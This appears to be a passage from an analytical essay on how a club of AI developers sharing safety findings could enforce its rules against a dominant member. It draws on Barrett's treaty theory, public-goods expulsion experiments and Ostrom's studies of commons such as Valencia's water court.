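M has to accept its penance, and it might refuse in the hope that the others will give in. Each smaller member loses 5 in every period of deadlock but loses nothing by waiving the penance. In theory M accepts because it expects the others to insist. If it expects them to give in, it will hold out, and they may well give in. The smaller members can resist more easily if they can agree on their response before a breach.

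The club also has to catch a larger share of breaches than it would need to if M believed the threat of expulsion. A single period of penance deters M only if the club catches at least 37 percent of breaches, compared with about 6 percent for expulsion. Three periods lower that to 14 percent, but a longer penance gives M more reason to leave. M would leave rather than serve one period if it could get more than 3.4 per period elsewhere, and it would leave rather than serve three if it could get more than 2.4.

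M could also do its penance badly. A club can see whether M has sent a report but may not know whether M has left out the most useful part. If M's findings during its penance are worth only 3, each smaller member gets 2 instead of 5 and has reason to forgive M in exchange for better reports.

Farrell and Maskin doubted that their test was enough for groups of three or more, because some players could make a separate deal. In this club, one smaller member could secretly pass the others' findings to M in return for early access to M's next discovery. The penance would then not punish M, because M would still receive everything it was supposed to lose.

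Penance is less dangerous to the public than expulsion because it is short, but M would still miss warnings that might prevent an accident. The club could keep sending M the urgent warnings. If these made up half the value of what M normally receives, one period of penance would still deter M, but only if the club caught about three quarters of breaches.

### What the theory of environmental treaties adds

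The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea of renegotiation to treaties, which must be self-enforcing because no court can make a country sign or comply. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), *N* identical countries decide whether to help protect a shared resource such as the ozone layer. If *z* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets *dz* − *c* and every other country gets *bz*. Countries see immediately who has cooperated, and they care almost as much about the future as about the present.

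Barrett's punishment is a form of penance. The offender cooperates alone for one period while all the others stop, and then everyone cooperates again. During the punishment, each of the others gets *b*. If they forgave the offender at once, each would get *dN* − *c*. They will therefore carry out the punishment only if

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*

When *b* and *d* are both 3 and *c* is 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. Other values allow full cooperation among four countries, or among 150. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999), the published version, concludes that three countries can be too many for some problems and that 200 can be a small number for others.

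Large groups can sustain full cooperation only when it brings little benefit. If *b* equals *d*, each country's gain from full cooperation that can be sustained is no greater than the value to it of one country's contribution. Suppose there are four countries and each contribution is worth 2 to every country, including the contributor. They can sustain full cooperation only if contributing costs each country at least 6 of the 8 it receives, which leaves a gain of at most 2. If contributing cost only 3, each country would gain 5 from full cooperation, but no more than two countries could sustain cooperation.

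*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion using two models. One is a repeated game. In the other, countries choose whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then maximise their joint benefit. In a worked example of this second kind of model, published by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, only three of ten countries sign. Each of the three gets 4,600. A fourth would get 5,600 if it signed but 6,200 if it stayed out. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten signed.

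With the same payoff function, all members of a group of three would sign, but only three members of a group of six would. With other payoff functions in the FAO's account, the number of signatories ranges from none to the whole group, so three is not a general limit for small groups.

These limits apply much less to a safety club. The countries in Barrett's model can't keep the benefits of a treaty from anyone, so they can punish an offender only by hurting one another as well, like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel. Barrett considered having only some countries stop cooperating, but those that continued would then be worse off than if the group had forgiven the offender. A safety club can cut off one member while the others continue to share, so punishing a member need not hurt the others more as the club grows. Barrett's limits would still apply to findings that members publish, or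 to joint research that benefits every developer, including those that didn't contribute.

Barrett also considered what happens if countries always comply with treaties they sign but are free not to sign. In that model, the treaty attracts just enough countries to make cooperation worthwhile. Each signatory stays in because the others would stop cooperating if it left.

M is in a similar position. If it stopped sharing entirely, the smaller members would stop too, because continuing without its findings would leave them worse off than having no club. This makes their threat to stop credible without a rule or any special resolve. The threat only deters M from stopping entirely, so M could still share less.

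The evidence for Barrett's theory is weak. In *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), Helland and Hovi tested it on 40 students in Oslo, who played for money in groups of five or ten. The theory predicts that more people will contribute when contributing costs more. In groups of five, doubling the cost should have raised the share of contributors from 60 to 100 percent. Instead, the share fell from 43 to 17 percent. It fell just as sharply after the researchers explained the penance strategy and told the players which of them should contribute.

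The experiment suggests that people may not use penance even when theory shows that it would work. But the students could not talk to one another or exclude anyone, so the experiment does not show whether members of a real club would forgive an offender.

Barrett also discusses why most countries comply with their treaties even though few treaties provide for sanctions. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that countries generally feel obliged to keep their commitments. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because countries avoid agreements that would demand much of them. The members of a safety club could likewise write an undemanding rule to satisfy M, and M could then share very little without ever breaching it.

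### Reducing M's access by degrees

A club could give each member access in proportion to what it shared in the previous period. If M shared a third less than it should, it would receive a third less in the next period, even if it had gone back to sharing in full. M would save about 0.7 by sharing less, then lose 2. The smaller members would lose nothing by restricting M's access, as long as M kept sharing.

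This is penance scaled to the offence, and M would accept it more readily. M would still net 2 while its access was reduced, so it would leave only if it could get more than 3.8 per period elsewhere. The penalty also suits small breaches, the kind M is most likely to commit.

The club would find it hard to measure what M has shared. M could send many trivial reports if the club counted them, or dispute every judgement if the club tried to assess their value.

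M might also respond to reduced access by sharing less. Barrett describes how this can happen with tit-for-tat, a strategy in which each player copies the other's last move. One defection then sets off endless alternating retaliation. The club can avoid this only if M accepts that it breached first and must share in full while receiving less.

### Automatic rules

Many treaties take effect only once a minimum number of countries have ratified them. A safety club could similarly agree to stop all sharing whenever M's contribution falls below a set level. But if M cut the value of its findings from 6 to 4, each smaller member would get 3 by continuing to share and 0 by following the rule, and all four members would want to waive the rule.

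Barrett found that most treaties have more parties than their minimum participation clauses require. He took this as a sign that the clauses usually help countries coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

The members could make the rule harder to waive, for example by requiring a unanimous vote. Farrell and Maskin mention work by Peter DeMarzo on agreements in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original terms. A veto is little use when everyone prefers a waiver, but it could protect a punishment that any member wants to keep. Unanimity would therefore work better for penance or reduced access than for expelling M.

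Another advantage of an automatic rule is that no smaller firm would have to propose punishing M, which might be awkward if M is also its supplier or investor.

### Letting an outside body decide

Firms, unlike countries, can sign contracts that courts will enforce. Barrett notes that such an agreement doesn't have to be self-enforcing. In the FAO's account of the prisoner's dilemma, a fine can likewise make cooperation each player's best choice, even if they meet only once.

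M saves 2 by withholding, so a fine of slightly more than 2 would deter it if the club caught every breach. If the club caught half, the fine would have to be slightly more than 4. The smaller members would keep receiving M's findings and might also receive the fine.

An outside body could also be given the power to expel M. It would not share the members' losses, so M would have more reason to believe the threat. But expelling M by mistake would end the club. If the body had a 5 percent chance of doing so in each period, the club would last only 20 periods on average, even if M never broke a rule. The power to fine is therefore more useful than the power to expel.

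The body would need the power to act without a complaint from the members, as FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerage firms, can. If enforcement depended on the smaller members suing M, they could agree to drop the case for the same reasons they would agree not to expel it. The body would also need its own access to evidence and a source of income that M couldn't cut off.

### Linking membership to something else M values

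The club could also threaten to take away something other than safety findings. According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer deterred free-riding by restricting trade between countries that joined and countries that did not. A threat to stop protecting the ozone layer would have been much less believable, since carrying it out would have hurt everyone.

For a developer, the linked benefit might be insurance, as in the American nuclear industry, or easier approval from regulators and large customers. Suppose the club noticed every breach and δ = 0.9. If M lost the benefit permanently after a breach but continued to exchange findings, a small benefit, worth just over 0.2 per period, would be enough to deter M. If M lost the benefit for only one period, it would have to be worth at least 2.2.

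The smaller members would have little reason to oppose this penalty, because they would keep M's findings. M could offer them extra findings in return for restoring the benefit, but that would be another form of penance.

Linkage moves the credibility problem to whoever provides the benefit. An insurer might not want to lose its largest client, and a government that relied on M's models might not want to withdraw its approval. Very large penalties can be the hardest to use. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy, and recommended dividing the climate problem among separate but linked agreements. A safety club could similarly keep its exchange of urgent warnings separate from the benefits it withdraws as penalties.

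### Expelling M at a loss

Members might expel M even though it hurts them, because if they forgave it, everyone else would learn that the rules don't matter. This is a sensible reason to expel a smaller member. Expulsion leaves the other smaller members with 3 per period instead of 5, a loss they would accept if they thought forgiving the offender had more than a 40 percent chance of destroying the club.

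The argument that expulsion protects the club's rules doesn't work for M, because the club would not survive without M. The argument is weak even if the others could manage without M. Suppose sharing reduced each smaller member's payoff by 3 instead of 5. Each would then net 7 with M in the club and 1 without it. Expelling M would be worthwhile only if forgiving it had more than an 86 percent chance of destroying the club.

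If members forgive M today, they will still need a harsh punishment to deter the next breach, so forgiveness may not gain them much. Farrell and Maskin describe a test by the economist David Pearce that accounts for this. A punishment fails the test only if the players could switch to another arrangement whose worst outcome would be better for all of them. Expelling M fails even this more lenient test if penance is feasible, because M and the smaller members all do better during M's penance than they would with no club.

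The threat of expulsion can deter M even if M isn't sure the others would carry it out, and this is the strongest argument for making the threat. People sometimes punish out of anger or principle, and M can't know exactly how its rivals' executives would react. At δ = 0.9, M gains 2 by withholding a routine finding but would lose 36 if expelled. If the club is certain to notice the withholding, a 6 percent chance of expulsion is enough to deter M.

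If M would lose 20 by sharing a finding, the chance would have to be 56 percent. A threat that is probably a bluff can therefore keep M sharing routine findings, but it won't make M reveal something that could end its lead. If M holds back a little at a time, each breach the others let pass gives it more reason to think they are bluffing.

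## Laboratory experiments in which groups can expel members

In theory, players who care only about their own earnings will often let a free-rider stay if expelling one costs them anything. In experiments, students playing for money regularly expelled free-riders at some cost to themselves, and contributions rose. However, they mostly expelled people they could easily do without, so the results are much weaker evidence about expelling a pivotal member.

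### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. Each of *n* players receives an endowment of *E* units and decides how many of them, *g*, to put into a common account. Every unit in the account pays *a* units to each player, including those who put in nothing. Player *i* therefore earns

πᵢ = *E* − *g*ᵢ + *a*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

The experimenters set *a* below 1 and *na* above 1, so each unit contributed returns less than one unit to the contributor but more than one to the group as a whole. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the safety club's notation, contributing a unit costs a player *c* = 1 − *a* and gives each other player *b* = *a*.

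When players have no way to punish one another, they typically contribute a little over half of their endowments at first and much less later. One remedy is to let each player pay to reduce another player's earnings. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2020) reviews earlier work and reports that this raises contributions but not necessarily total earnings, because both the punisher and the target lose money. Clear gains in total earnings often appear only late in the game or when the game is long.

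### Expulsion from groups of sixteen

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested expulsion on 128 students at Brown University, in groups of 16. The players knew from the start that each game would last 15 periods. In each period, each player received 10 units and earned 0.2 units for every unit in the common account. Each player would earn 32 units if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed.

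In games with expulsion, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then vote to expel any number of them. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player spent the remaining periods in a separate group, with an endowment of only 5 units and no votes. Players paid a quarter of a unit, or about one US cent, for each vote that led to an expulsion, and nothing for unsuccessful votes.

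Four groups played one game without expulsion and then one with it. Four other groups played two games with expulsion. The percentages in the table are shares of the endowment. For the expulsion games, they include only players still in the main group.

| Game | Contributions in period 1 | Later contributions | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in period 3, 8% in period 15 | none |
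| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% in period 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% until period 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in periods 10–13 | 1.25 |

Players contributed more from the first period, before anyone had voted, so the threat of expulsion had an effect by itself. The threat worked even better in players' second game with expulsion, when they contributed more and expelled fewer people. One group expelled nobody in its second game and still kept contributions high.

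Everyone the groups expelled was the lowest or second-lowest contributor at the time. However, Cinyabuguma and colleagues report in their longer working paper that 17 of the 32 expelled players had contributed something in their last period in the group, on average about 6 of their 10 units.

Expulsion votes also worked as warnings when they fell short of half. Players who received them tended to contribute more in the next period, and the more votes they received, the more they raised their contributions.

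Expulsion also raised average earnings, even counting the expelled players. Each of the twelve games with expulsion had higher average earnings than any of the four games without it. This is a better result than individual punishment usually achieves, probably in part because expulsion required a majority vote. In three experiments where individuals could punish each other, between a fifth and a third of the punishments targeted the group's highest contributors, often out of revenge. About 18 percent of the votes in the expulsion games were also against players who had contributed more than average, but there were never enough to expel a high contributor.

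Majority voting would protect members of a small club less well. At least eight players had to agree to expel someone from a group of 16, but in a club of three, two members who resent the third would be enough.

### Smaller groups

Losing one member matters little to the earnings of a group of 16. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, made expulsion more expensive by using groups of six and a return of 0.6 per unit. Their 96 students in Bonn played ten periods with expulsion and ten without, some starting with expulsion and others without it. Voting was free, but losing a full contributor cost each remaining player 6 of the 36 units they could earn per period.

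The groups expelled 33 of the 96 players, 16 of them in the first two periods. Those who remained contributed more than 80 percent of their endowments for most of the game. If expelled players count as contributing nothing, the average was around 70 percent, well above the level when groups could not expel members. Average earnings also rose, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

In these experiments, the rule allowing expulsion was in place when the game began, but Dannenberg and colleagues let groups decide whether to have one. Their 460 students played in groups of five, with a return of 0.4, for four phases of five rounds each. Before each phase, half of the groups voted on whether to allow expulsion. For some of these groups the rule was free, while for others it reduced everyone's endowment from 10 units to 8. An expelled player kept the endowment but got nothing from the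 common account until the next phase.

| | Free rule | Rule costing 20% of endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups adopting it in phase 1 | 30% | 4% |
| Groups adopting it in phase 4 | 96% | 52% |
| Average contribution without the rule | 41% | 41% |
| Average contribution with the rule | 76% | 74% |
| Average earnings without the rule | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Average earnings with the rule | 15.7 | 12.4 |

Most groups rejected the expulsion rule at first and adopted it only after seeing contributions fall without it. The founders of a new safety club are in a similar position to a group in its first phase, and may well leave out an expulsion rule they will later want. By then, adding one could require the consent of the member it would be used against.

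The other half of the groups had no vote and played under the rules a matching group had chosen. Their contributions were almost the same as those of the groups that voted. This suggests that an expulsion rule could work even if a club took it from a government or an industry body instead of writing its own.

The costly rule raised contributions about as much as the free one, but it left players poorer than they were without it. Even so, about half of the groups had adopted it by the last phase. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that players care about a fair outcome as well as money. A club that spent heavily on audits and hearings could likewise improve compliance but reduce the benefit to its members.

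### Warnings and suspensions

In the experiments described so far, groups expel an offender for the rest of the game or phase. A real club would be more likely to start with a milder sanction.

Levy (2019), in *Two strikes and you are out!*, compared immediate expulsion with a rule that required a formal warning first. He used 17 groups of six students and a return of 0.4. After a warning, players raised their average contribution from 6.25 units to 7.33. But groups that could expel a player immediately contributed more overall, although the difference was statistically clear only in the first of two ten-period games. Levy found no significant difference in how often groups expelled players, and the average group size was 4.6 with warnings and 5.1 without them.

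This is evidence against graduated sanctions whose first step carries no penalty. Under Levy's rule, players could not lose their places for a first offence, so they had little to fear until they had received a warning. Unsuccessful votes also served as warnings in the Brown experiment, but players there already knew the group could expel them in the next vote. A club could therefore warn members informally while keeping the power to suspend them for a first serious breach.

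Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, studied what happens when excluded members return. They put 208 people, mostly students, into groups of four for 20 periods. At the start of each period, the common account held 20 units per active player, and each player could take out up to 20. Each unit left in the account paid 0.4 units to each player, so taking less amounted to contributing more. Two votes could suspend a player, who then received 10 units per period.

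Some groups could suspend a player for one period, some could do so for three, and some voted on a length of one to three periods. Without suspension, players took an average of 16.9 units. They took 10.1 when suspensions lasted one period, 5.0 when they lasted three, and 7.3 when the group chose the length.

Suspension made members cooperate, but average earnings hardly changed. They were 21.9 without suspension and between 21.6 and 22.6 with it, because suspended players earned little and the others went without their contributions in the meantime. Players who were not suspended did earn more. For a club of four, the overall result is less encouraging than the one from groups of 16.

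Some players also took revenge when they returned. Solda and Villeval counted how many of them voted to suspend every other active player in the group.

| Suspension | Returning players who voted against everyone |
|---|---|
| One period, fixed by the rules | 43% |
| Three periods, fixed by the rules | 27% |
| One period, chosen by the group | 8% |
| Two periods, chosen by the group | 50% |
| Three periods, chosen by the group | 46% |

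When the group could have suspended an offender for three periods but chose only one, the offender seems to have seen this as lenient. When it chose a longer suspension, the offender was more likely to retaliate. Part of the difference may be because groups gave longer suspensions to worse offenders, who might have been more vengeful anyway. But Solda and Villeval still found the difference after controlling for how much the players took and how often the group had suspended them before.

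A similar difference appeared in how much players took after returning. Under fixed rules, players suspended for three periods took about four units less than those suspended for one. When the group had chosen the length, players took no less after the longer suspension than after the shorter one.

This supports writing severe penalties into a safety club's rules and using a short suspension for a first breach. If the club might need long suspensions, it would do better to set their length in advance, so that an offender has less reason to blame the other members. Resentment matters more in a club than in the laboratory, because a resentful developer can share less without anyone being able to prove it.

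### What happens when the threat ends

Many players stopped contributing in the last period because they could no longer be expelled afterwards. In the Brown experiment, contributions fell sharply in period 15 of all three kinds of game with expulsion. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, contributions dropped at the end of each phase to about the level of groups without an exclusion rule.

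Cinyabuguma and colleagues contrasted this last-period drop in contributions with the much smaller drop in experiments where players cooperated because they had talked to one another or had chosen their partners. They suggested that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept players from learning to trust one another. The effect was not permanent, since the same players returned to high contributions as soon as a new game with expulsion began, but a developer that leaves a club for good has no similar chance to resume cooperating.

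The threat can also end for one member at a time. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2015), in *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion*, studied teams of six workers who each chose an effort level from 1 to 9. The lowest effort in the team determined the output, up to a maximum of 7. In the basic version, a worker who chose effort *e* in a team with output *Q* earned

20*Q* − 10*e* + 50

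The six workers did best if they all chose 7, but a worker who expected a colleague to choose 1 did best to choose 1 too. A manager, who also benefited from output, could replace up to three workers per round at a cost of 20 each. Some managers could do this in every round, some could never do it, and some could do it only during a worker's first five rounds.

In the second half of the 30 rounds, average effort was 7.0 when the manager could always replace workers, 3.7 with a five-round probation, and 3.0 when the manager could never replace them. Workers who passed their probation immediately reduced their effort by 1.1 points on average. A club that gave its founders or its largest member a permanent place could expect a similar decline. A major developer also has a permanent place in practice if it knows that expelling it would do the others too much harm.

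The threat of replacement also worked when managers saw effort less clearly. In some teams, a worker's measured performance differed at random from actual effort by up to two points. Average effort was still 7.2 when managers could always replace workers. Managers tolerated low output more in these teams, but replaced workers more often overall, in 32 percent of rounds instead of 21 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for a club that has to rely on imperfect evidence, although a missing safety report is much harder to detect than a two-point error.

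Safety can similarly depend on the weakest performer, because one developer's accident can harm the others. But the manager in this experiment could hire a replacement, so the team always had six workers. A club that expels a careless developer gets no replacement and still faces the danger from that developer's models.

### What it would cost to lose a full contributor

Expelling a member reduces the remaining players' earnings more in some of these experiments than in others. If everyone in a group of 16 at Brown contributed fully, losing one player would reduce each remaining player's earnings from 32 units to 30. In a group of five with a return of 0.4 and the free exclusion rule, it would reduce them from 20 to 16.

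Players would still earn something if nobody cooperated, so a better measure is the share of the gain from cooperation that they would lose. The table shows this share for one departure from a full group in which everyone contributes everything. The last row is for the earlier example of a club with one major developer and three smaller ones.

| Group | Members | Each member's gain from cooperation | Gain after losing one | Share lost |
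|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 16 | 22 | 20 | 9% |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 6 | 26 | 20 | 23% |
| Levy | 6 | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues (free rule) | 5 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Solda and Villeval | 4 | 12 | 4 | 67% |
| Club that loses its major developer | 4 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The actual losses from expulsion in the laboratory were smaller because groups expelled their lowest contributors. In their working paper, Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated that an expelled player would have brought each remaining player another 2.83 units, or about ten US cents, over the seven periods left in the game. A full contributor would have brought each of them about 14 units.

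None of these experiments gave one player more to contribute than the others, so none tested whether a group would expel a member like the major developer. The closest evidence comes from groups in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues that had shrunk to three players. Every player in these groups was pivotal, because if one left, the other two would each get back 0.4 units for every unit contributed, or only 0.8 units in total. Even so, about one in ten of the groups with an exclusion rule ended up with two players.

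These groups had ended their own chance to cooperate, so people do sometimes expel a member they need. But the players they expelled were again the lowest contributors, and the rest of the group may have expected little more from them. A club would find it much harder to expel a major developer that had shared valuable findings for years and then withheld one.

Equal endowments also made it easy to choose whom to expel, because the player who contributed least was both the worst offender and the one the others would miss least. In a safety club these can be different firms. A major developer that withholds half of its findings may still share more than anyone else, so a club that expelled its lowest contributor, as the students did, could lose an honest smaller firm. The club would have to judge each member by what it could have shared, which the students did not have to work out.

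### Why people expelled others at a cost, and whether firms would

Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the Brown experiment so that selfish players who knew the others were also selfish would never expel anyone. The game had a known end. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had found that cooperation was possible in such games when voting is free, but the fee for successful votes in the Brown experiment ruled it out.

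The players expelled people anyway, even in period 14, when only one more period remained. In the four groups that had first played without expulsion, the average number of expelled players rose from 3 to 4.5 in that period, as groups threw out members who had started to free-ride near the end. The voters could have gained almost nothing from this. Most likely, some people are willing to pay a little to punish a free-rider. Cinyabuguma and colleagues pointed out that not everyone has to be willing, because the threat is credible if enough players suspect that others are. Even a selfish player may then vote for an expulsion to frighten the rest into contributing.

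Resentment seems to have influenced the voting. In the working paper, players who contributed less on average cast more votes against low contributors than generous players did. Cinyabuguma and colleagues thought that people who felt forced to contribute might have been especially unwilling to excuse others from contributing. The pattern was weaker among players who were never expelled.

Expelling a member can also leave the rest of the group better off. Dannenberg and colleagues analysed a model in which most players dislike unequal earnings and will contribute if the others do, but one player is selfish. That player's free-riding makes the others unwilling to contribute, so nobody does. Once they exclude the selfish player, they lose no contributions, and the remaining four can contribute without being exploited.

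This second motive would apply fairly well to companies. If three developers are withholding information because a fourth never shares any, a board could approve expelling the fourth on purely commercial grounds. But this requires that the remaining members can do well without the offender, so it supports expelling a smaller member but not one the others depend on.

Resentment is probably a weaker motive for a company than for the students, who gave up a few cents, decided alone and stayed anonymous. Lawyers and a board would probably have to review a company's decision to expel a major rival, and they would ask what the company gets in return for losing that rival's warnings. The delay would also give people time to calm down. But a company can care about its reputation for keeping its word, while an anonymous student in a single session has little reason to.

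Companies could also renegotiate the punishment. Cinyabuguma and colleagues did not let the students in their experiment talk, so an offender could not apologise, promise to do better or offer something in return for staying. A club of AI developers would therefore probably be no more willing to expel a member than the students were, at least when the others need the offender.

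## Comparative studies of commons and trade associations

The students in these experiments mostly played with strangers in a single session. Farmers who share an irrigation canal punish people they will live beside for decades, and missing a turn at the water can ruin a crop. Some farming communities have enforced their own rules for centuries, mostly with very small fines.

Economists call a canal or a fishery a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Each user gains by taking too much and leaving the upkeep to others. Many scholars concluded that such resources needed private owners or government control. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described communities that had managed them in other ways. She examined mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan,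 and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these arrangements was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom identified eight features that helped to explain why these arrangements lasted, and called them design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users owe is related to what they may take.
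3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation, each handling its own problems.

She considered the list speculative and was not yet willing to argue that any of the principles was necessary.

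Clear boundaries come first because people have little reason to look after a resource if outsiders can take the benefits. In 1483, residents of the Swiss village of Törbel signed articles that denied newcomers any right to the common pasture, even if they bought land in the village. Existing members decided whom to admit.

A closed group can still overgraze its pasture, so Törbel also limited each member's use. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. Cheating was hard to hide because the village counted the cows to work out how much cheese each family would get.

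### Who watched whom in Valencia

Near the Spanish city of Valencia, the farmers on each of seven main canals run their own irrigation community. They elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal. In most years water is scarce and passes along each canal in a fixed order. When the water reaches a farmer's gate, he takes what he needs without wasting any, and the rest moves on to the next farm. A farmer who isn't ready misses his turn.

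Monitoring takes almost no extra effort under this system because the next farmer is already waiting by the canal and can see what the one before him is doing. Hired guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canals. The farmers watch the ditch-riders, and the syndic can lose his job if he doesn't distribute the water fairly.

Every Thursday morning, the syndics hold a water court outside the cathedral, without lawyers but with plenty of onlookers. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision, and the others rule immediately. A very small club would find this recusal rule hard to copy, because excluding the accused and the accuser from a club of four would leave only two judges.

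Fifteenth-century records from Castellón, which had a similar irrigation system, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The accuser received a third of each fine. About two thirds of offenders appear only once in a year's records.

Ostrom used records from Castellón to estimate how often farmers there stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. The records contain about 200 thefts from these 25,000 opportunities, or 0.8 percent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers passed up about 97 percent of their chances to steal.

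The fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Stealing water in a dry season could save a whole crop, so a farmer who considered only the fine would have stolen whenever he needed to. Offenders also faced some humiliation in front of their neighbours, and farmers had reason to obey as long as they believed others were obeying too.

### Sake, fines and banishment in Japan

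For Japan, Ostrom relied on Margaret McKean's study of the villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka. The villages usually opened their common land only during set periods, so anyone found there at other times was obviously breaking the rules. Most of the villages hired "detectives" who patrolled on horseback in pairs. In some villages this was among the most prestigious jobs open to a young man, while in others all eligible men took turns.

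A detective dealt with an occasional offence quietly by demanding cash or sake, which he could keep. The village took the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to get back his equipment and horse. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how willing the offender was to make amends. The most severe penalties were complete ostracism and finally banishment, which the villages used only occasionally.

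One former detective remembered finding thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening day too late. If they had been banished, the village would have lost many of its most important families. The offenders instead donated to the village school, in place of the usual payment in sake. If the leading members of a safety club broke a rule they thought was mistaken, the club could uphold the rule with a similarly modest penalty while reconsidering it.

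Enforcement also varied with the danger. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one village broke the rules, and almost everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised with the offenders and expected the problem to pass, and the commons survived. But during a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, when a single broken dike could have done great harm, all the adult men, including the regular guards, patrolled together every night to watch one another.

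### Why the first penalty was small

Small first penalties limit the harm from false alarms, but Ostrom thought they also made sense when the offender was clearly guilty. Most people in these communities were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did. She called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term Margaret Levi had used for taxpayers, who choose to pay partly because they know that the state can force those who refuse.

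Someone who normally obeys the rules may still break one in an emergency. A heavy fine could make that person resentful and less willing to cooperate afterwards, while a small one is enough of a reminder. The people imposing the penalty might also need similar understanding one day. If someone keeps breaking the rules, the people imposing the penalty have reason to increase it, to stop the offender and discourage imitators.

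Catching an offender also reassures everyone else. The offender learns that other cheaters will probably be caught too, and the monitor learns how well the group is complying. In Castellón, about a third of farmers dealt with a guard in a year, so news of enforcement spread widely. A safety club would lose much of this benefit if it kept small penalties secret from other members.

Unlike the formal warnings in Levy's experiment, the villages' first penalties still cost the offender something.

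### Testing the principles on more cases

Ostrom derived her principles from a small number of long-lived communities. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested them on research published after her book. They scored 91 studies from 1 (strong evidence against the principles) to 5 (strong support), and the average was 3.73. Nine mostly theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which suggests that many objections came from theory rather than fieldwork.

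They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and recorded which principles were present in each. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all. If a case description was unclear about a principle, they left that entry blank. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Principle | Cases with data | Success rate where present | Success rate where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
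| Clear boundaries around users | 63 | 79% | 8% |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 42 | 71% | 36% |
| Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 92% | 10% |
| Users help to change the rules | 49 | 74% | 27% |
| Monitors present | 63 | 76% | 14% |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 96% | 20% |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 65% | 25% |
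| Quick, cheap dispute resolution | 42 | 76% | 25% |
| Right to organise | 51 | 68% | 30% |
| Several layers of organisation | 51 | 68% | 36% |

Each principle was associated with success, although the evidence for having several layers of organisation fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Monitors who answered to the users had the strongest association, at 0.79 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The figure for graduated sanctions was 0.40. Four of the 17 successful communities had no graduated sanctions, while seven of the 19 unsuccessful ones had them.

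These figures treat each principle separately. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) examined which combinations of principles worked. They recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which required the community to avoid serious conflict and distrust as well as damage to the resource. The 39 successful cases averaged 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the 30 failures averaged 4.3.

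They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. Only 27 cases had complete information. Among these, four combinations led to success, and three of them included graduated sanctions. No principle was enough for success by itself.

Baggio and colleagues concluded that the most important principles across all types of resource were rules that fitted local conditions, benefits in proportion to contributions, and graduated sanctions. This ranks graduated sanctions higher than the earlier counts did, perhaps because they work best alongside other principles. Information on graduated sanctions was missing for 21 of the 69 cases, including 12 of the 20 fisheries. The researchers repeated the analysis twice, treating every principle with missing data first as absent and then as present. The successful combinations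 changed, so the ranking is tentative.

### What the case studies can't show

Neither review shows that adding graduated sanctions to a struggling group would make it succeed. High trust may help a community both look after its forest and agree on fair penalties, so healthy forests and fair penalties could appear together even if the penalties did little.

Monitoring can also be a response to poor conditions. Cox and colleagues describe Agrawal and Chhatre's study of 95 community forests in India, in which forests with guards tended to be in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forest was already in trouble. A safety club might similarly hire auditors only after members began to suspect one another, and a simple comparison of clubs with and without auditors would then make auditors look harmful.

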